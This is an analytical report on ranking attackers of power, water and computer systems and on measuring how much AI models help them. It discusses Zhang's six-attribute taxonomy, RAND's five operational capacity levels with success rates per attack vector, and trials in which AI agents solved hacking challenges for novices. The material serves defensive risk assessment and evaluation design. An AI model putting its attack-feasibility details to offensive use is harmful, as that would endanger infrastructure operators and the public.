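# Threat-actor capability tiers for attacks on physical and digital infrastructure

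## What attacker tiers measure and how AI uplift is defined

A capability tier is a level on a scale that ranks attackers by skill, people, money, time and assets, whatever their motive. People who protect power grids, waterworks, factories and computer networks use such scales because no site can afford to defend against every attacker. A locked gate and a decent password will stop a casual intruder but not a military intelligence service with a year to spend, and a small town that tried to protect its waterworks against such a service would have no money left to maintain them. With tiers, a planner can say which attackers a defence should withstand and which it leaves to somebody else, usually the state.

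Much of what these planners protect is called critical infrastructure. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), use the term for systems such as energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance, whose disruption would seriously affect public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. They note that security analysts have long labelled attackers as nation-states, criminals or hacktivists (who attack for a political cause). They argue that these labels help in setting priorities but don't show how AI changes what each kind of actor can do. The labels also mix motive with ability. A hacktivist may be a schoolboy running somebody else's script or a trained team, and the two call for quite different defences.

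AI evaluators, who test whether a new model would help someone do harm, need tiers for a different reason: their results depend on whom they imagine using the model. An explanation of basic networking helps a beginner but not a professional. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found little agreement about who the attacker was. Magic described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without further detail. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in the two fields Zhang examined, cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction. Zhang proposes a taxonomy of six attributes, each with its own tiers. An older scale from the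 research organisation RAND has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, ranging from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

Capability is only one of the things that decide whether an attack happens. The attacker must also want to carry it out (intent) and must find a suitable target open to him at the time (opportunity). Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, keep several of these parts separate in their risk models. In its simplest form their calculation is:

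expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Intent mostly affects the first two terms, and capability mostly affects the third. The two overlap because people seldom attempt what they believe is beyond them, so an AI system that makes an attack look feasible may add attackers as well as improve those already trying. A tier describes what an attacker could do if he tried, so estimating how many will try requires other evidence.

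### A water pumping station

A utility that pumps treated water up to a tank on a hill, for example, uses both information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). Its IT is the office computers that handle email, billing and staff records. Its OT is the computers and networks that run the physical process. At the small pumping station, a sensor measures the water level in the tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates machinery, starts the pump when the level drops and stops it when the tank is full. The PLC, the operator's monitoring screen and the network that connects them are all OT.

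Real waterworks use PLCs this way. *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), mentions PLCs switching pumps to fill tanks and reservoirs and pacing the flow of chemicals.

Switching off the pump may not cut off the town's water, because the tank may hold a day's supply, a second pump may start, or an operator may drive out and run things by hand. To predict how a change at the controller would affect the water, an intruder needs process knowledge, the engineering understanding required to turn control of a machine into a chosen physical effect, which computer skill does not provide. The incident that prompted the CISA alert shows the gap between access and physical effect from the defender's side. Attackers accessed a PLC at a US water facility, but the local water authority took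 the system offline and switched to manual operation, and CISA reported no known risk to the drinking water or its supply.

### Two senses of access, control and scale

Three words recur in the study of attackers, and each has two meanings that are easy to run together.

| Word | Of the attacker's own assets | Of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Access | He can use resources closed to the general public, such as a university laboratory | He can reach the system at all, for instance the station's PLC |
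| Control | He owns those resources, so no third party can withdraw them | He can make the process do what he intends |
| Scale | He keeps large facilities running over time | One operation can affect many sites or people |

The middle column comes from Zhang. Its tiers of "operational infrastructure", meaning the physical and digital assets an attacker can already use, differ in access, control and scale. Zhang treats these assets separately from money, which measures what the attacker could still acquire. In the right-hand column, this report extends the taxonomy to targets, which Zhang does not do, because the analysis of incidents needs terms to describe them.

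An attacker can have access to resources without access to the target, or the reverse. Someone with only a home computer is at the bottom of the asset scale but can still reach a PLC that a utility has left open to the internet. A state agency with its own data centres may find no way into a station whose controller isn't connected to anything. An attacker's tier therefore doesn't determine their "opportunity", which depends largely on access to the target. Sometimes both kinds of access have the same source, as when a utility employee's badge gives them access to restricted resources and to the controller.

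### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Marginal uplift is the change in what a given attacker achieves with an AI system, compared with the best means available without it. The word "uplift" alone has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists competing definitions: a RAND paper defines it as any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute uses it with bad actors and harmful tasks in mind, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next.

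Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p₀ without AI and p₁ with it. Researchers can report the uplift as a difference in percentage points, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ / p₀, which shows how many times as likely success is with AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) favour the ratio in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They define it as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without AI, who can still use web search and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing. Because the ratio has no units, they argue, researchers can compare it across tasks scored in different ways.

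The ratio becomes infinite when no one succeeds without AI, because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a warning of a wholly new capability, which deserves the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable, but the warning doesn't show how large the increase is, because a rise from zero to one success in a thousand triggers it just as a rise from zero to certainty does. A control group can also have no successes by chance. If none of 80 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

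Neither measure means much without a stated attacker and baseline. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), specifies both in its cyberattack threshold. The attacker is a moderately skilled person, for example one with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and the baseline is "other publicly available research or tools". The choice of attacker can also change what counts as success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives the example of a poorly equipped lone actor, for whom the relevant test might be whether he can finish a procedure with second-rate materials and no new equipment. That test would be irrelevant for a well-funded group, which would not face those limits.

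Studies of AI uplift use different baselines. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the organisers blocked large language models; the other group had the same resources plus the models. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to the open internet. Murray and colleagues build their baseline from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, and assume attackers who make little or no use of AI. A developer about to release a model may instead want to compare it with models anyone can already download. A model could provide substantial uplift over the open internet but almost none over those existing models. Zhang notes that studies without a shared baseline measure uplift from different starting points.

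A no-AI baseline is the simplest of these to state, but it is getting harder to maintain because control participants may secretly use a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this contamination among the threats to a trial. It also offers a template for reporting results that includes the population and task, the AI condition, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period.

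### An invented example with three steps

The figures in this example are invented. An attack on the pumping station succeeds only if all three of its steps do: knowledge (understanding what change to the process would do damage), access (reaching the station's PLC) and control (making the station's pumps do what the attacker intends). If the steps are independent, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of the three steps. Attacker A is a beginner, Attacker B is a practised team, and AI improves only the knowledge step.

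| | Knowledge | Access | Control | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A without AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| A with AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| B without AI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.432 |
| B with AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.486 |

The chance of success for A, the beginner, has grown fivefold, which is a gain of 0.4 percentage points. For B, the practised team, it has grown by only one eighth, but that is a gain of 5.4 points. The beginner therefore gains more in relative terms and the practised team gains more in absolute terms, so a headline could correctly say that either gained more.

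The ratio and the difference disagree because access and control cancel out of the ratio. For A, that leaves 0.5 / 0.1, the improvement in the one step that AI affected, so the ratio can be large even when the attack almost never works. The difference still includes the other steps, so A's gain is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 and B's is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6. A improved four times as much as B at the step AI affected, but its low chances of success at the next two steps removed nearly all of the benefit.

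If one step has a near-zero chance of success, it limits the chance that the whole attack succeeds. With perfect knowledge, attacker A's chance would still be only 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. With certain access as well, it would reach 5 per cent and could rise no further unless his control of the pumps improved. That 5 per cent is a ceiling, the most an attacker of a given tier can achieve while a named constraint stays in place.

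A defender who cares about the total number of successful attacks needs to know how many attempts each group makes, as well as the difference AI makes per attempt. B's gain per attempt is 13.5 times A's. If beginners like A make more than 13.5 attempts for every one by a practised team like B, AI adds more successes among the beginners, even though each beginner remains very unlikely to succeed. The number of attempts depends on intent and can't be inferred from an attacker's tier.

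The example assumes that the steps are independent and that AI improves only one of them, and both assumptions are doubtful in practice. A person who learns how a pumping station works will probably also get better at controlling it, which would push A's gain above fivefold. But people who get past the first step with AI's help may be weaker at the later ones than the few who got that far unaided, which would lower the gain. If AI also raised A's access from 0.2 to 0.8, his chance of success would rise twentyfold to 0.02, and he would still fail in 98 of 100 attempts.

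### Who gains most in trials and contests

The best direct evidence on skill tiers in cyberattack comes from a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 participants hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools and half without. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Both estimated gains were larger for novices, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The speed figures also cover only participants who finished, and those who finished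 with AI may differ from those who finished without it.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, which combines basic skill with the motivation to carry on, so AI seems to have affected intent as well as capability here. On the harder chains, nearly everybody failed with or without AI. Attacker A is in roughly the same position, with a real early gain that a later step cancels. These results support the trial's recommendation to measure the bottleneck tasks.

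Results from the NeuroGrid hacking contest show how much the choice of measure matters. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security) reports that about 73 per cent of 120 AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of 958 human-only teams, and that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) draws on the same contest and reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. These findings need not conflict, because solve rate and productivity are different quantities. Neither result establishes what AI caused, since teams chose whether to enter with AI, and the figures come from Hack The Box, which hosted the event on its platform. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern across their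 nine risk models in whether AI helped low-level or high-level attackers more.

All such figures go out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reran the challenges from the RAND trial using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. A person did little beyond dealing with processes that had hung. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include an AI-only condition to detect when the human merely passes on the model's work. In such cases, the person's skill hardly matters for the task, and a tier based on that skill loses much of its meaning there.

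How far this applies to the pumping station depends on the step of the attack. The challenges used vulnerable computers that nobody was defending. An agent of this kind might well make Attacker A almost certain to gain access to a station with similar weaknesses, but the test included no pumps and provides no evidence about controlling a physical process. Even if access were certain, A's chance of success would be 0.5 × 1 × 0.05, or 2.5 per cent.

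## A 2026 taxonomy that ranks attackers by access, control and scale

The beginner and the practised team in the pumping station example differ only in a few invented probabilities. An evaluator testing an AI model has to find people who can stand in for such attackers and decide how much money, time and equipment to give them. Zhang, who submitted his taxonomy in June 2026, found that AI developers mostly do not state these assumptions.

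### Attackers in the developers' safety policies

Zhang's survey covered all twelve developers that had published a frontier safety policy by 21 April 2026. The same twelve appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research nonprofit that tracks these policies. In a frontier safety policy, a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model has passed a threshold, such as being able to help people build a biological weapon. Zhang copied out every phrase that described an attacker and sorted the phrases into those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and those about cyberattack.

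Magic's 2024 policy describes its attacker in the most usable terms, as an undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. With the model's help, this attacker has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". An evaluator could test this by recruiting good students, giving them three months and tracking what they spend. The evaluator would still have to decide, for example, whether the attacker works alone and what equipment the attacker already owns.

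Microsoft's policy describes cyber attackers in phrases such as "low-skilled actor" and "a well-resourced and expert actor". An evaluator has to guess whether "well-resourced" means $50,000 or $50 million, so two teams could both follow the policy faithfully while testing for quite different attackers. Anthropic and xAI, like Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, described no cyber attacker.

The three best-known developers have all published new texts since the versions Zhang read, though little has changed on this point. Zhang read version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The current version, 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July and explains one label. In the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a "well-resourced team" might be a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. This example gives evaluators a budget and a level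 of education, but no deadline.

The survey uses a version of Google's framework that Google had replaced four days before Zhang's cut-off date. The new version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still has "low to medium resourced actors" in its CBRN threshold, and its cyber threshold mentions no attacker. Zhang recorded "well-resourced state actors" for Google under cyberattack, but the new text uses that phrase to describe who might want to steal the model. Zhang may therefore have been generous in counting it as a description of who would misuse one.

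In May, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its middle cyber tier covers models that give substantial uplift to "small organizations", and the matching CBRN tier refers to "novice actors" with a basic technical background. Neither tier specifies a budget or a time limit. The older Preparedness Framework, which Zhang surveyed, remains OpenAI's main policy. OpenAI was rewriting it in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but still used it on 1 September to designate its Astra model Critical for cyberattack (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

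In the new texts, the developers also measure uplift against different baselines. Google's misuse thresholds use a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. A model that only matched the best of 2023 would show no uplift against Anthropic's baseline but might show a good deal against the other two.

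### Six attributes and 29 tiers

Zhang's remedy is a grid with six rows, one for each attribute of an attacker. An evaluator picks a tier from each row, or a range if the facts are uncertain, and writes the result as a string of letters and numbers.

| Attribute | What it measures | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Skill in using and modifying AI models | Basic, Intermediate, Advanced, Expert, Pioneer |
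| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Expertise in the relevant kind of harm, apart from anything AI provides | Uninformed, Aware, Educated, Skilled, Authoritative |
| Organizational capacity (C) | The people involved and how they work together | Siloed (1 to 4 people), Group (4 to 12), Specialized (12 to 30), Structured (30 to 100), Institutional (100 or more) |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Assets the attacker can already use | General, Privileged, Dedicated, Extensive |
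| Financial capacity (F) | Money available for the operation | Minimal (under $1,000), Low (up to $50,000), Moderate (up to $1 million), High (up to $10 million), Substantial (above that) |
| Time horizon (T) | How long the attacker pursues the aim, including preparation | Impulsive (under a day), Expedient (up to a week), Deliberate (up to a month), Sustained (up to six months), Enduring (longer) |

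The taxonomy has five rows of five tiers and one row of four, or 29 tiers in all. Taking one tier from each row gives 12,500 possible profiles. Magic's attacker would be T4, and his $1 million would put him exactly on the line between F3 and F4.

The name "technical sophistication" is a little misleading, because the row covers only skill with AI. An experienced hacker who only types questions into a chatbot is S1. His hacking skill belongs under domain knowledge, where Zhang has in mind biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and offensive cyber expertise. That list leaves out knowledge of the physical process, which matters in attacks on waterworks or power grids. A retired waterworks engineer might be P1 at breaking into computers and P5 at predicting what a pump will do, and a network intruder might be the reverse. One P rating can't describe both, so anyone who applies the grid to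 physical infrastructure should rate process knowledge separately.

Zhang derived most of the tiers from theory. He took the organisation tiers, for example, largely from a model of terrorist groups that its author had applied to 254 cases. The tiers for money and time rest more directly on records of past attacks. A study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Zhang puts the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $900,000 and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo at about $69 million, both in 2026 dollars. The attribute is meant to measure how much attackers could have spent, but these figures record what they did spend, so a rich group that carried out a cheap attack would look poorer than it was.

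The time tiers have a similar weakness. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant on "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before somebody notices. The median in 2025 was 14 days. Zhang accepts that the figures leave out preparation and calls them proxies. They also depend heavily on the defender. If an alert administrator catches a patient intruder on the third day, the dwell time is three days.

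### The four tiers of the attacker's assets

In the row for operational infrastructure, access, control and scale all refer to the attacker's own assets and not to the target.

A General attacker has only what the public can get: ordinary computers and phones, the internet, open-source software, free datasets and computing power that anyone can buy. A Privileged attacker can use something closed to the public, usually through a job or a place at an institution. Zhang's examples include university and company laboratories, regulated materials, private source code and administrator rights. He considers this difference in access the most important of the three breaks between tiers.

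A Privileged attacker relies on access that someone else can revoke, such as a university laboratory pass or an employer's password. Dedicated attackers differ in having control, because they own and run the assets themselves. These assets might include a private laboratory, a computing cluster, custom software tools, machines isolated from any outside network, or reliable supply channels.

Extensive attackers differ from Dedicated ones in scale. They keep large facilities running over time, such as high-containment biological laboratories, cyber operations centres, factories or enough computing power to train a leading AI model. This lets them run several complex operations at once, which a group with one private laboratory can't do. Attackers at each tier are therefore limited for a different reason: they can't get access to what they need, they could lose it, or they don't have enough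 of it.

Zhang based the control break on the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz published in 2013 to help investigators organise what they know about an intrusion. They describe each intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. In Zhang's summary, the adversary fully owns and controls Type 1 infrastructure, while Type 2 infrastructure belongs to an intermediary. An investigator who traces an attack to a server needs to know which type it is, because the owner of a Type 2 server may be a bystander. Zhang instead uses the distinction to mark whether somebody else can take the asset away. On his scale, Type 2 corresponds to Privileged and Type 1 to Dedicated.

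Money has its own row because turning it into assets takes time. A single row for "resources" would give the same rating to a group that already has a bench of industrial controllers for rehearsing an attack and a group that has $100,000 but no bench. The second group must find a seller, wait for delivery and set the equipment up, and at any point a supplier may turn the group away or report it. If the group has only a week, the money may be worth very little.

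The assets also affect what AI can add. In Zhang's account, they determine which steps of an attack the attacker can take immediately and which must wait for a purchase. The group with the bench can test a model's suggestion the same afternoon and ask again if it fails, while the other group can't tell whether the suggestion is any good. AI may help the group without a bench plan its purchases, but that is a different task, which an evaluator would have to test separately. A missing asset can therefore limit the whole attack, as weak control of the pumps did for the beginner at the pumping station.

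AI may also change the assets themselves. A set of custom software tools is one mark of a Dedicated attacker, and a coding agent can now write a lot of software for anyone with an account. No model can issue a laboratory pass or build a containment facility, so the control break will probably weaken first for software. Evaluators who rate an attacker's assets should state whether the rating includes what AI could make for the attacker.

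### A criminal group and the test designed for it

Zhang's worked example for cyberattack is a small criminal group that wants money, with the profile [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2].

| Rating | What the tier means | Zhang's description of the group |
|---|---|---|
| S3, Advanced | Builds tools and automated workflows around AI models | Intermediate fluency with AI |
| P2, Aware | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Limited knowledge of the particular target |
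| C2, Group | A few people under informal leadership | Five people under informal leadership |
| I3, Dedicated | Owns and runs purpose-built infrastructure | Commercial attack tools and rented infrastructure |
| F3, Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | Moderate funds |
| T2, Expedient | One day to one week | Wants a quick payoff |

The group has money and some skill with AI but knows little about its target. Zhang infers that a model would help it most by supplying that knowledge. He would test whether the model speeds up research on a target and lowers the expertise needed for particular methods of attack. He suggests using knowledge-retrieval benchmarks and testing over several continuous sessions rather than one, because five people can keep up a joint effort for days.

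His other example needs a different test. A radicalised graduate student in microbiology, [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4], works alone for months with less than $1,000 and access to a shared university laboratory. She already has much of the knowledge that the criminals lack, so Zhang would test whether a model helps with planning and logistics, using participants with doctorates. Describing both attackers as "moderately capable" would give no reason to design separate tests.

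Zhang's general advice also applies to the test for the criminal group. Participants should get hints that cover whatever the group already knows, so that failing at an elementary step doesn't hide the model's help with a harder one. They also need time to learn the test environment before scoring starts. The evaluator should spend roughly as much on computing as the group could. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models did better on cyber tasks with a larger budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A test that costs $50 may badly underestimate what a group with several hundred thousand dollars could do. The group's time and money should also determine how many attempts the model gets, since a model that usually fails in five tries may well succeed once in a hundred.

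Recommending knowledge-retrieval benchmarks fits poorly with the S3 rating. People who can build automated workflows around a model would have it do the work, as the coding agent did with the challenges from RAND's trial, rather than use it mainly to look things up. A retrieval benchmark wouldn't measure that kind of help, so the test for this group should include an agent that carries out whole tasks.

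### Rented and hijacked machines

The asset rating doesn't match the description. Zhang defines a Dedicated attacker as one who owns his infrastructure, and he expressly excludes resources that a third party can take back. Rented servers fall under that exclusion because the hosting company can close the account at any time. Zhang lists computing power that anyone can buy under the General tier, so by his definitions the servers belong two tiers lower than he puts them. The attack tools might raise the group to Privileged if the sellers deal only with buyers they trust, but nothing in the description makes it Dedicated.

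A looser reading of "control" could justify the rating, because the group sets up the servers for its own purposes and runs them daily. That reading would also make everyone who rents a server Dedicated, which would remove the distinction between using servers and owning them.

A group that rents servers may lose them in the middle of an attack if the hosting company acts on a complaint. Defenders can plan for that, but not against a group that owns its machines. Similarly, the developer of a closed AI model can shut an attacker out, whereas an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can keep it for good. Zhang wrote the taxonomy mainly for developers of open-weight models because nobody can recall such a model after release. Yet the taxonomy classes a free download as a General asset and introduces control only at the third tier. An attacker at the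 bottom of the scale can therefore hold a powerful tool that no third party can withdraw.

Botnets are harder still to place. These are networks of computers or routers that criminals and states take over without the owners' knowledge. As Type 2 infrastructure, they should be Privileged at most, because the attacker doesn't own the machines and any owner who found out could unplug theirs. But a botnet can include many thousands of machines and run for years, which looks more like the scale of an Extensive attacker. Zhang's ranking puts scale above ownership and has no level for an attacker that has only scale.

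He could fix this by rating access, control and scale in three separate rows. That would make eight attributes, and he cites a well-known limit of seven, plus or minus two, on what people can comfortably handle at once. Separate rows would also suit the analysis of targets, where the same three words have their other meanings. An intruder can reach thousands of controllers without being able to direct any of them, so scale doesn't depend on control in that analysis either.

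### Attributes that move together

Zhang maintains that each attribute captures a distinct aspect of an attacker and that a tier in one row doesn't restrict the others. This is true by definition, but in practice the attributes tend to go together. An organisation that runs high-containment laboratories has more than $10 million, probably has more than a hundred members, and took longer than a week to reach that point. Many of the 12,500 profiles must therefore match no real attacker.

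This would be a serious fault if evaluators added the tiers into a score, because a state agency would get credit for the same strength four or five times, but Zhang proposes no such score. The same problem creates a risk when an evaluator changes one attribute and holds the rest fixed, because some of the resulting attackers could not exist. Zhang presents changing one attribute at a time as an advantage of the grid.

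Simpler schemes avoid this problem but lose information. *Threat Models* (2024), from the AI security company Irregular, sorts attackers by expertise alone, from non-technical people up to nation-states, and pairs each level with the kinds of help an AI model might give, such as more expertise or more scale. The scheme fits on one page, but its example of the middle level, the "niche expert", is a cybercrime organisation, so a skilled individual and a gang fall in the same level. RAND's five levels likewise combine headcount, money, time and skill.

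Zhang replies to such schemes that unusual combinations are worth looking for. His example is a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and patience. A planner would have to place them too high or too low on a scale where all attributes rise together. That seems a good enough reason to keep the rows separate, as long as evaluators check that an attacker like the one they have in mind could plausibly exist.

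### Whether raters would agree

Zhang assessed his own taxonomy against thirteen criteria from a published method for building taxonomies and found that it met them all. Eight criteria are formal, such as that no two tiers within a row overlap, and five are matters of judgement, such as whether the scheme is concise. At least the claim that tiers don't overlap is doubtful, because a cell of four people fits the descriptions of both Siloed and Group.

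Zhang didn't give the same descriptions to several people to see whether they chose the same tiers. His own examples suggest they often wouldn't. He rates the criminals S3, though he describes their fluency with AI as "intermediate", which is the name of S2. He rates the graduate student S2, the tier for people who run models on their own systems, though she has hardly used AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which is S1. Including the rating for the rented servers, three of the twelve ratings are doubtful. These may be slips, and two profiles are a small sample, but other people who use the scale will know it less well than Zhang does.

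A proper test would be cheap. Researchers could write twenty descriptions, have several people rate them separately, and calculate Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that allows for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two people guessing evenly among the four asset tiers would agree a quarter of the time. If the raters agreed on 60 per cent of cases, κ would be 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. A weighted version would suit ordered tiers because it would treat I1 against I3 as a worse disagreement than I2 against I3.

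Zhang argues for a shared vocabulary because two laboratories can believe they are measuring the same risk while imagining different attackers. A common grid, he says, would reveal the difference without forcing either to adopt the other's view. The mistake over rented servers supports his case. Readers can find it because he defined his tiers and wrote the rating down, whereas a policy that only mentions "well-resourced" actors is too vague to check for a similar mistake.

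Zhang compares the situation to ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Researchers found that six major agencies disagreed widely, with correlations between their ratings as low as 0.38. Differences in which attributes the agencies chose to assess accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence, and a common list of attributes would deal with that part. The other 62 per cent had different causes, and agencies can measure the same attribute differently, just as two evaluators can agree to rate a group's assets and then choose different tiers. Zhang's grid therefore needs clearer rules for borderline cases as well as wide adoption.

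### The proposed audit and registry

Zhang would build the taxonomy into documents that developers already publish. A developer would use all six attributes in its safety policy to describe the attackers it worries about. In the model card, the report that comes with each new model, it would explain how its tests accounted for each attribute.

An independent body would then audit both documents, following the model of audits for ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. The first audit would check whether the policy covers all six attributes, and the auditors would repeat it whenever the developer changed its attacker profiles. The second would compare the tests for each new model with the profiles in the policy. Zhang sees no need for the renewal every three years that ISO 9001 requires, because every release and every relevant change would bring a new audit.

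The same body would keep a public registry of profiles and results, without any details that could help an attacker. The registry would follow the grid, so readers could see which kinds of attacker developers had tested for and which they had neglected. Zhang models it on the registry where economists record the plan of an experiment before they know the results. Developers would likewise file their profiles first, so they could not decide after a worrying result that the attacker in the test had been unrealistically strong.

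The plan relies on developers taking part. By Zhang's account, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no description of attackers, even though their models cannot be recalled once released. The first audit would also be easy to pass. Zhang asks auditors to verify that a policy addresses the six attributes sufficiently, and his own example of a criminal group has a rating for all six despite the error over the rented servers. To catch that error, auditors would have to compare each rating with the facts behind it, which would require rules on borderline cases that the taxonomy still lacks.

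## RAND's five levels of attacker and the older scales behind them

Zhang's grid requires six judgements about each attacker, while RAND's older scale requires one because it combines people, skill, time, money and infrastructure into a single ranking. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), in which Sella Nevo and five colleagues ask how an AI developer could stop someone from stealing a model's weights, the trained parameters that hold its abilities. RAND calls the levels of this scale "operational capacity" levels.

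| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access to the organisation | Individual professional hackers |
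| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure, no access except for insiders | World-renowned criminal hacker groups |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
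| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The levels describe operations rather than the groups behind them. A skilled hacker who sends the same attack to everyone on the internet is running an OC1 operation. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but save OC5 for a handful of targets. A planner who learns that a hostile state is interested in a waterworks therefore still doesn't know which level to expect.

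The budget column understates states' resources. Ten million dollars shared among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries. RAND points out that states reuse the tools they build, so a new operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. In RAND's example, an analyst might estimate the cost of one serious browser vulnerability at $500,000. That is half of an OC3 group's budget, but a state may already have such a vulnerability available.

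OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but already have access to the organisation. RAND groups them with the syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. OC3 therefore reflects the defender's costs as much as the attacker's ability.

RAND's definitions use "access" both for access to the target ("access to the organization") and for the attacker's own assets ("access to state resources"). Zhang's taxonomy uses the word only in the second sense.

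### Chances of success for 38 attack vectors

RAND defines an attack vector as a method that brings a thief closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or using an exposed password. It listed 38 vectors and interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who estimated how feasible each vector was for an operation at each level. The researchers then showed the experts draft scores to correct and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. RAND disregarded any opinion that documented cases contradicted.

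Each score from 1 to 5 covers a band of 20 percentage points in the chance of success. Here are three vectors from RAND's table, with the scores written as percentages. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed, and an air-gapped network has no connection to any other.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving people to get in) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
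| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

An amateur has roughly a 50 per cent chance of fooling somebody but at most a 20 per cent chance of finding and using a new flaw. An air gap makes digital entry much less likely to succeed. Even an OC4 operation, with 100 people and a year, crosses one in no more than 40 per cent of attempts.

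Of the 38 attack vectors, OC1 scores above the lowest band on 10, OC2 on 15, OC3 on 29, OC4 on 37 and OC5 on all 38. The largest jump is from OC2, the lone professional, to OC3, but the scoring method exaggerates it. RAND scored each level by its most capable member on each vector. One OC3 score may therefore describe an employee and another a criminal syndicate, and a single OC3 attacker need not have all the capabilities scored for that level.

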